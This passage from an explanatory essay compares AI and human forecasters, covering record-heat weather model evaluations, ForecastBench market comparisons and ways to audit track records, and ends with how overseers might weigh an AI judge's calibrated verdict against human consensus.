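| Best use plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerator is the best forecaster on the extremes but by far the worst overall. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that someone who expects to be judged only after a catastrophe loses nothing by predicting catastrophes that don't come. The public often judges forecasters this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning of it, though Italy's supreme court later acquitted them.

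Selecting cases by what the forecaster predicted is safer, since that doesn't make a calibrated forecaster look biased. Another partial remedy is to add near misses. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) adds marginal cases of heat, frost and severe storms to a collection of disasters on which developers can test their models.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and also ran checks that counted false alarms. HRES still came out ahead, so the dilemma alone can't explain their result. But Zhang later worked on a second study, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022 and found that the ranking depended on the score. HRES did best when only the broken records counted, but at longer ranges it did worse than all three AI models under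 a score that also covered false alarms. The table uses the forecasts of record heat to show why.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and raised 11. HRES therefore caught 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms. An overseer who acts on these forecasts as they stand should prefer HRES if missing a record is worse for her than about 3.3 false alarms, and Aurora otherwise. Neither score reflects this trade-off for every overseer, because the one that favours HRES ignores false alarms and the one that favours the AI models can penalise a false alarm three times as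 heavily as a similar miss.

Biegert and colleagues also split the second score into parts, much as Murphy split the Brier score. The four models' forecasts of extremes were about equally informative, though Pangu-Weather's were the least so. Most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration, which a statistical correction can repair. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same correction to every model's forecasts before scoring them. After correction, the AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, had the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

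### Probabilistic AI models on record heat

All these AI models give a single number. Their developers train most of them to minimise squared error, so the number is close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES instead simulates one possible future, which may overshoot or undershoot. A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which give a probability of a new record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, made that comparison in October. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They scored every forecast, including those for days without a record. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble,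 and 21% lower for WeatherGen. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble lowered its score by 14%. Record heat occurred about 1.5 times as often as the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right on average.

Wessel and colleagues also report that 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. This is weaker evidence than the Brier scores because it covers only records that were broken, and an ensemble could score better by exaggerating the heat. The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI models on this measure despite its worse Brier score.

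*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a second October study, tested four AI ensembles on the same year's weather, but counted a record only if it beat everything from 1979 to 2021, rather than from 1979 to 2017. WeatherNext 2's training data ran to 2021, so a temperature that beat the record as of 2017 was not necessarily new to it. When checked against ERA5, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold at almost every forecast range. The results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model did clearly worse.

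Much of the gain on heat came from giving fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts, about 99% of the improvement came from cases in which no record fell. Fewer false alarms help anyone who has to act on the warnings, but they don't show that the model predicted the records any better. For cold far beyond the old records, the AI models did better on the events that happened. There were only 28 cases of heat that far beyond the record, many of them perhaps from the same few events, so performance on the most extreme heat remains almost untested.

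All of these comparisons also depend on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European centre's own analysis of the same year, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models lost much of their lead when the team checked them against ERA5 instead of the centre's analysis, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble did better. The team used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations as a tie-breaker, and the AI models did better again, with WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records 10% to 19% lower. Zhang and colleagues had checked most of the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the centre's analysis. When Van Velthoven and colleagues checked every model's 2020 forecasts against the same data, the AI models had smaller errors on record temperatures under ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors under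 the centre's analysis. HRES still predicted the strength of record winds more accurately under both.

Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to share the weakness, because they learn from the same history. For heat, the two October studies are good evidence against that, although each covers a single year. This may be partly because a record in one place is often ordinary weather elsewhere, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from the hotter place. An overseer can't tell from the word "unprecedented" alone that a case lies outside what a model has learned.

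### Conditional and causal questions

The AI systems that matched superforecasters in 2026 were answering questions such as who will win an election. Conditional questions are about what will happen if something else does, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters. The test result is second-hand and comes from older systems, and the institute is working on a new test.

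Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the overseer's question. Suppose the county has a relief channel that can carry water around the campground. Its engineers usually open the channel when the river is high and never when it is low. Over 1,000 nights, the record looks like this:

| River | Channel | Nights | Nights with a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Open | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| High | Shut | 10 | 7 (70%) |
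| Low | Shut | 900 | 9 (1%) |

A forecaster who knows only this record and hasn't seen the river should give a 50% chance of a flood if the channel is open and about 2% if it is shut. Both figures are calibrated, but the first is higher because managers open the channel on dangerous nights. A manager who used these figures to decide whether to open it would keep it shut, even though opening it on a high-water night lowers the risk from 70% to 50%.

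The manager needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices with everything else held equal. In the table, that means comparing only nights with high water. Alexander points out that an AI system could hold many more factors equal. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast, but an AI could forecast them all at modest cost. The answer would still be wrong if an important factor were missing, and nobody has yet shown how well the method works.

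A record of causal forecasts is hard to build because people see only the outcome of the choice that was made. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, no one sees what the defendant would have done if released. Prediction markets have the same difficulty, since they can pay out only on events that people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on, again and again. This will show whether AI systems can tell the three types of question apart, but a good record in the game may not carry over to real policy.

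These are often the forecasts that overseers most need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether her own action would change that chance.

### Forecasts of AI progress

According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though questions about it can look just like the ones on which good forecasters earned their records. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One miss at 5% proves little, but most of the misses have been in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t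 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

People who already expected rapid progress did better than this on tests of AI ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

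| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Score on OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Score on Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

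The revenue forecast failed because an earlier trend did not continue. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. The starting figure in the survey was also outdated, but tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

Some forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

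Progress happened to be fast, and anyone who always predicts fast progress looks good in a fast period, just as a forecaster who always exaggerates looks good on record-breaking days. So overseers would be mistaken to simply trust whoever was most optimistic. They would need a slow period to tell whether the optimists had insight or just predict fast progress out of habit.

The longer-range forecasts have also moved mostly one way. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters could have predicted that their next revision would be to an earlier date, they should have moved the date already. But a run of surprises could produce the same trend, so it is only weak evidence of underreaction. Nobody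 can check calibration on this question because the event hasn't happened, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, clear questions may not carry over to it.

### Does the crowd's record hold up any better?

When a model fails because conditions have changed, overseers have reason to turn to people only if human judgment remains reliable under the same change. In forecasting AI progress, it mostly hasn't. The superforecasters had the best general record but were among the worst on this subject. The AI systems made the same mistake, so averaging their forecasts with the superforecasters' would not have helped.

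The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied the intuitive skill of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that its cues predict what happens, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A commander who has fought hundreds of house fires can meet both conditions, but someone who picks stocks generally can't, however long his career. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when the conditions don't hold, and that experts often fail to notice where their skill ends.

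Feedback can mislead even when it is prompt. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease.

By these conditions, people have little advantage over a model when the inputs go beyond the record. A forecaster who has never seen such heat has had no practice predicting it either, and the October studies didn't test human forecasters on it. Hurricane forecasters did beat the older models at predicting sudden strengthening, but they had seen that rare event before.

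People do best when the link has changed and they can see the change, as the crowds that forecast COVID-19 cases probably could when governments brought in new restrictions. Even then, noticing a change is easier than knowing how much it alters the odds. If the model gives a 15% chance of a flood and the panel knows that the county raised the bank last month, the panel can tell the manager that 15% is too high. But it has never seen a flood season with the new bank, so it has little basis for saying whether the right figure is 10% or 2%.

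## How can each side's track record be audited?

Even a record from the right river in the right season can mislead the manager if someone kept it badly. A company that sells flood models might show her only the forecasts of its best version, and her panel might remember being more worried before a flood than it was. An audit guards against both. It has six steps, which are the same for the model and the panel:

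1. Collect estimates that carry a date and that nobody could edit afterwards.
2. Get the outcomes from someone other than the forecasters.
3. Compare the two sides on the same cases.
4. Score both with a proper scoring rule, alongside a simple baseline.
5. Check calibration separately for each type of case.
6. Test whether either side's estimates add information to the other's.

The early steps matter most, because no scoring rule can rescue a forecast that somebody wrote after the flood.

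### Dated estimates

When a storm changes suddenly, the Hurricane Center may issue a special forecast between the regular ones, but Cangialosi and colleagues still score the original forecast. Otherwise a forecaster could keep a bad forecast out of the record by replacing it.

Software can stop forecasters from changing their forecasts after submitting them, even when they have reason to cheat. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest in which each AI system first submits a short code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code, but changing them would produce a different code. After the deadline, the system reveals its forecasts and the number, and anyone can check that they match the code. A match proves that the forecasts weren't changed, but a company could still hide poor forecasts by entering ten systems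 and advertising only the luckiest. An auditor therefore also needs a list of everything the company entered.

Human panels often fail at this first step. A committee's minutes may record the decision to clear a campground but not the probability it was based on, and asking the members afterwards doesn't help. In an experiment reported in 1975 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

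Even a written forecast can't be scored if its wording is vague, because the forecasters can claim to have been right whatever happens. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A panel's track record can also become outdated when its members change. If two of the manager's five advisers leave, the old average still includes their estimates. She can correct for this by recording each adviser's estimate before any discussion and recomputing the average for the three who remain.

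Models change faster than panels do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi made several small improvements to its forecasting system between January and July 2026, so someone who buys the system in December may not get the version that received the published score. A buyer can ask the seller to keep the old version running alongside the new one until the new one has its own track record.

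### Outcomes from someone else

The manager should define a flood in advance, for example as a particular reading on the river gauge, so that her panel doesn't decide afterwards whether water on the lower path counts as one.

The Hurricane Center doesn't fully meet this standard, since its own analysts decide where each storm was. They also smooth the storm's path, so the recorded centre can be five or ten miles from where the storm was at a given hour. That gap matters little for a two-day forecast, with a typical error of about 50 miles, but more for a 12-hour forecast with an error of 20 miles.

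Treating a consensus as the truth is a worse fault. ForecastBench (2025), a conference presentation, describes scoring market questions against the crowd's forecast until the real outcomes arrived. If the crowd gave an event a 30% chance, a model that gave it 60% received a provisional penalty of 0.09 and a model that copied the crowd received none, even if the event later happened.

If the true outcomes are never learned, the accuracy of a human consensus can't be measured. Suppose three doctors vote on whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. Their majority is right on 90 scans and a model is right on 95, and the two are never wrong on the same scan. Biopsies would show that the model is more accurate. But a hospital that treats the doctors' vote as the correct answer will give the doctors 100 and the model 85, because the two agree on only 85 scans. The hospital will conclude that the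 model is much worse, and more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

### Leaked answers in back-tests

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so developers often run a "back-test", in which a language model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. Back-tests can be unreliable because the answers are already on the internet and perhaps in the model's training data.

Many back-tests rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, setting the cut-off to the day each question opened. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cut-off for 71% of the questions, and at least one that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One search about North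 Korean missiles, with a cut-off in November 2021, returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023.

The researchers then had a language model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Given only pages without leaks, the model had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. It scored 0.108 when given the pages that leaked the most, which would look like real skill. A typical back-test probably gains less from leaks, because the researchers chose questions with a leaked answer.

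Better filters help keep the outcome out of search results when a model is tested on past questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used a second model to screen the search results and blocked websites likely to show the outcome. In a later check on half of the questions, another model flagged only 1.5% of the results that passed, but these affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The company FutureSearch has its servers withhold every document from after the simulated date, and reports that systems rank about the same in these tests as on live questions.

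No filter can remove what a model learned in training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers' stated cut-off dates are only rough. They asked GPT-4o, whose official cut-off was October 2023, about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November, and it identified none. When the prompt gave its cut-off as November, it produced the correct date, though this may have been a guess because the press had already discussed a visit. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* describes a more direct check, which uses events that nobody could predict from the information supplied. A model that predicts them anyway was probably trained on text written after they happened. Models showed signs of this when they picked election winners from candidates' biographies.

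Even the choice of questions can leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is 2025 and that the question has been settled can infer that the answer is no.

The most reliable way to audit a forecasting record is to ask questions about future events and wait for the outcomes, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do. The AIA Forecaster matched the superforecasters in a back-test, on questions that had already been resolved, so that result deserves less weight than the results from those two benchmarks.

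### The same cases for both sides

Questions often differ in difficulty far more than forecasters differ in skill. When Murphy ran 12 configurations of AI forecasting systems on 400 questions, the question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and the configuration for less than 3%. Murphy's system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index over two sets of questions, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 on the one set it answered. On that set Murphy's system scored 71.9, so half of its apparent lead came from the difference in questions, and chance could easily explain the other half.

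An auditor who has both sides' forecasts for the same cases should study the difference between the two sides' scores on each case. This removes most of the variation that comes from the cases themselves.

If the two sides answered different questions, as the superforecasters of 2024 and the AI systems of 2026 did, the auditor has to adjust for difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

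For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench uses the squared error of the market price as each question's difficulty. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. If it didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who gave 70% scores 0.05 worse than the market in the first case and 0.15 better in the second.

Other questions have no market price, so the Forecasting Research Institute estimates their difficulty with a regression on the scores of everyone who answered them. The regression can be used to compare forecasters who had no questions in common, such as GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.02 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The new model would seem 0.01 better than the superforecasters. But the old model's knowledge was more out of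 date by 2026, and if that alone made its score 0.02 worse, the superforecasters are ahead by 0.01.

Adjusted scores are also easy to misread. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in 2024. Their lead over the market was 0.0173 on both dates. The index fell because the average difficulty, the last term in the formula, had risen by 37%. An AI system's August score was therefore not on the same scale as the superforecasters' April score.

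The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how uncertain the question is. But Dominus found that forecasters on average compare best with the market when the price is near 50%, so a forecaster with many such questions will look too good. Correcting for this would barely change the superforecasters' score.

### A baseline to beat

If an event happens 10% of the time, someone who always answers 10% will get a Brier score of 0.09, so a score of 0.08 is only slightly better. The Hurricane Center measures skill against a simple baseline, which also shows how hard a season was to forecast. In 2025 the official errors for Atlantic wind speed were 40% to 50% larger than usual for forecasts made 60 or more hours ahead, but the baseline's errors were up to 90% larger than usual, so the storms were unusually hard to predict.

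An average score can also hide how well a forecaster does on the cases an overseer cares about. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others has a Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets a better overall score of about 0.10. A manager who worries about rare floods should still prefer the first, so she needs a separate score for rare events.

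Where a prediction market exists, its price is the natural baseline. ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets models see the price, which makes copying easy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's models with and without the market price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Nearly all their apparent skill therefore came from the market, and their changes to the price made the forecasts worse. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

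### Testing 527 entries at once

By 11 August 2026, 527 ForecastBench entries had answered enough market questions for Dominus to test each against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Before the correction, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, had seemed better.

A correction is needed because some entries will beat the market by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two should still appear to beat it at the usual significance threshold, and two did. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. With 527 tests, the smallest must be below 5%/527, or about 0.01%, the second below twice that, and so on. Every entry up to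 the last one that meets its limit passes. Cassi's p-value was 0.4% and the superforecasters' was 1.7%.

Entrants saw a price from ten days before the forecasts were due, but the benchmark scores them against the price on the due date. The newer price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843), so the tests were harder than Dominus suggests in writing that no entry beat the price it was shown. Some of the 442 entries may have matched or beaten the price they saw. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries did better than Dominus estimates they would have by copying the older price, though Dominus didn't test how many did so by luck.

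The result also depends on correcting for winners and losers separately. In a joint correction, the hundreds of clear losers would have raised the limit to about 4%, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. Separate corrections are better here, because the existence of many bad forecasters is no reason to be lenient with the good ones. But Dominus estimated the p-values from 2,000 random resamples, so none could be smaller than 0.05%. As a result, no single entry could have passed on its own, however good it was, though Cassi and the superforecasters would have failed with any number of resamples.

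Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard. A cleaner test of Cassi would use only later questions. The superforecasters therefore have the better claim to have beaten the market, though on only 57 questions.

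Picking the winner of a large contest is also risky because contests can reward gambling. Suppose every question depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on one party and answers 90% or 10% scores 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but in a contest with many such gamblers, the winner will usually be one of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event decides the ranking.

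### How many questions are enough?

In FutureEval's spring 2026 season, the bot team scored 1.25 points below the professionals on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Half the width of that interval is 3.62 points, or about two standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.8. Multiplying by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The number of questions needed to detect a true gap of d is

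n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the true gap is 1.25 points, n is about 1,650. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years, and by then nobody would be using the bots in question. With 99 questions, the chance of detecting such a gap was only about 10%.

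Tests against a market price need similar numbers of questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if a model's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points, showing that its Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's takes about 350 questions, and showing an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400. They test for an advantage in one direction only, which needs somewhat fewer questions than a two-sided test. Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, so an auditor needs more if, for example, ten of them depend on the same election.

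A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two forecasters are equal, because it is more likely when there are fewer questions. With three questions, almost anyone is statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster. Metaculus warns readers not to mistake its spring result for a tie.

An equivalence test can support the claim that two forecasters perform about equally. The auditor decides in advance how large a gap would matter, and accepts the claim only if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside that margin. Using the 90% interval keeps the risk of wrongly accepting the claim at 5%. In spring, the interval for the gap between the bots and the professionals ran from about −4.3 to 1.8 points, so the test supports equivalence with a margin of five points either way, but not with a margin of three.

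The summer gap was only 0.26 points, smaller than spring's, but its 90% interval ran from about −5.6 to 5.0. Summer therefore narrowly fails the test that spring passes and is weaker evidence of equality.

An overseer who wants to replace an expensive panel with a cheap model only needs to show that the model isn't much worse. The acceptable margin should depend on the decision she is making. If the teams in FutureEval really are equally good, she would need about 225 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out that the bots are three or more points worse.

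### Calibration by type of case

Errors in different subjects can cancel out. Suppose a market gives a 20% chance to each of 50 possible wars and 50 possible election upsets, and five of the wars and 15 of the upsets happen. Twenty of the 100 events happened, so the market looks perfectly calibrated, though its forecasts were too high for wars and too low for upsets. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual ways of splitting a Brier score were designed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't transfer easily to tournaments on mixed topics.

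Dividing the record by subject leaves few cases in each group. If a calibrated model assigns a 10% probability to each of 20 events, anywhere from zero to four of them could easily happen. An auditor who checks enough groups will therefore find one that looks miscalibrated by chance, so the auditor should choose a few groups that matter to the decision before looking at the results.

Small groups of forecasts are most misleading when the outcomes are linked. Paleka and colleagues consider a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the others, and a favourite wins. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated because one in five of their 10% forecasts came true, but they have the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

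### Added information and copying

As the 800-day rain example showed, comparing scores can't replace the test for added information. Many of the 442 entries that lost to the market on ForecastBench may still contain information that the price lacks. Dominus tested whether they beat the price, but not whether combining them with it would give a better forecast.

Copying can make one side look redundant when it isn't. If a model starts from the market price and adjusts it for a little news, the test will show that the price adds nothing once the model's forecast is known. An overseer might then stop paying for the market, and the model would lose its best source. The overseer should also test a version of the model that has no access to the crowd's estimate. FutureEval hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots for a similar reason.

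### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

An overseer who skipped the comparisons and certified anyone who was calibrated could certify a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra model forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster can't randomise, the opponent can prevent calibration, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But they prove that a forecaster who randomises can always be calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

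In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tallies how often it rained after each. If one of these forecasts has matched the frequency so far, she uses it. Otherwise, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Rain would make the record of the 40% forecasts worse and that of the 50% forecasts better, and a dry day would do the reverse. She chooses between the two at random, weighting the choice so that neither outcome makes her overall record much worse on average. Her forecasts end up within about ten points of the observed frequencies, and a finer scale brings them closer.

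A cleverer test wouldn't solve the problem. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test examines one forecaster's record over a fixed period and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it almost as reliably. To see why, imagine a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities that govern the weather. If the opponent had to announce them in advance, the forecaster could pass by repeating them. By a basic theorem of game theory, a forecaster who can randomise does just as well without the announcement, so some random method of forecasting is very likely to pass the test whatever the weather does.

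Few real forecasters would game a calibration test this way, but the theorems show that passing one can't prove knowledge. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead, since it also rewards resolution. That score depends partly on how predictable the weather is, so the auditor still needs a second forecaster for comparison.

Comparing two forecasters solves much of this problem. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of the two knows the true probabilities, an auditor can identify which one by checking who gave the higher probability to the whole sequence of events. This fails only if the other's forecasts are nearly the same. The same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed grouping the days by both forecasts at once, as the table for the 800 days does, and checking calibration in every group. A forecaster who knows nothing will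 generally fail this test if a knowledgeable one takes it too.

If neither forecaster knows much, comparing them only identifies the less ignorant one. The comparison also can't show that the winner has any knowledge of her own. With Foster and Hart's method for correcting forecasts, someone who knows no meteorology can beat any miscalibrated expert in the long run just by relabeling the expert's forecasts. An overseer who dismissed the expert because of this result would leave the winner with no forecasts to correct.

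## How should those who oversee AI systems weigh a model's verdict against human consensus?

People who oversee AI systems often have no equivalent of the river gauge, which eventually shows whether the flood model or the panel was right. They also have to judge a large volume of long, technical work. Many now ask a second AI model for a verdict, either alongside a human panel or instead of one.

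Overseers most often have to choose between a model's verdict and human consensus when grading answers. Developers train language models partly on these grades, so a model can learn mistakes that recur in them. The same choice comes up when somebody reviews outputs for harm and when a company decides whether a new system is safe to release, which happens far less often but has higher stakes. Here, the "system" is the AI under review, and the "model judge" is the AI model that gives a verdict on it. They may be two copies of the same model.

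### Facts, tests and values

Some of these questions have a later outcome, such as whether a piece of medical advice injures someone. The condition for deference applies to them as it does to whether a flood occurs.

For other questions, overseers can check the answer directly and don't need to defer to anyone. If an AI system writes a program to sort a list, running the program on test lists is better evidence than anyone's opinion of the code. A proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid, whatever the model judge and the mathematicians expected. People still have to decide whether the tests cover enough cases and whether the formal statement means what they intended, but they have much less left to disagree about.

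No outcome can settle a question about values. Suppose a patient with a terminal illness asks a chatbot how long she has. A model judge may be perfectly calibrated about survival times, and even about how many patients a blunt answer would upset, but that is no reason to defer to it on whether the chatbot should be blunt. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, go further and argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That claim is too strong for any particular panel, since five raters hired online may not share the patient's preferences. Still, the way to check a model's prediction of what people want is to ask them.

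Many questions mix facts and values. For example, whether an answer is too dangerous to show depends on how likely it is to hurt someone and on how much worse an injury is than the loss of a useful answer. An overseer can take the probability from a model and still decide for herself how to weigh the injury against the loss.

Decisions about whether to release an AI system are the hardest mixed case, and there is almost no track record for them. A company releases only a few systems a year and never learns what would have happened if it had released the ones it held back. Even a model judge with a good record on single answers has no record on release decisions.

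### Is a language model's stated confidence calibrated?

How much weight a model's verdict deserves depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

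These scores favor accurate models, because each model forecasts whether its own answer is right, which is easier for a model that is nearly always right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence on every question, and it did only 0.04 better than that. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by the same method, but did about 0.10 better. This volunteer was much better than the model at telling good answers from doubtful ones, which is what an overseer wants from a judge's confidence, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

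After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, which tends to damage its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used exam questions from 57 subjects to compare six models before and after this further training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format brought the total increase in the gap to 15.8 points.

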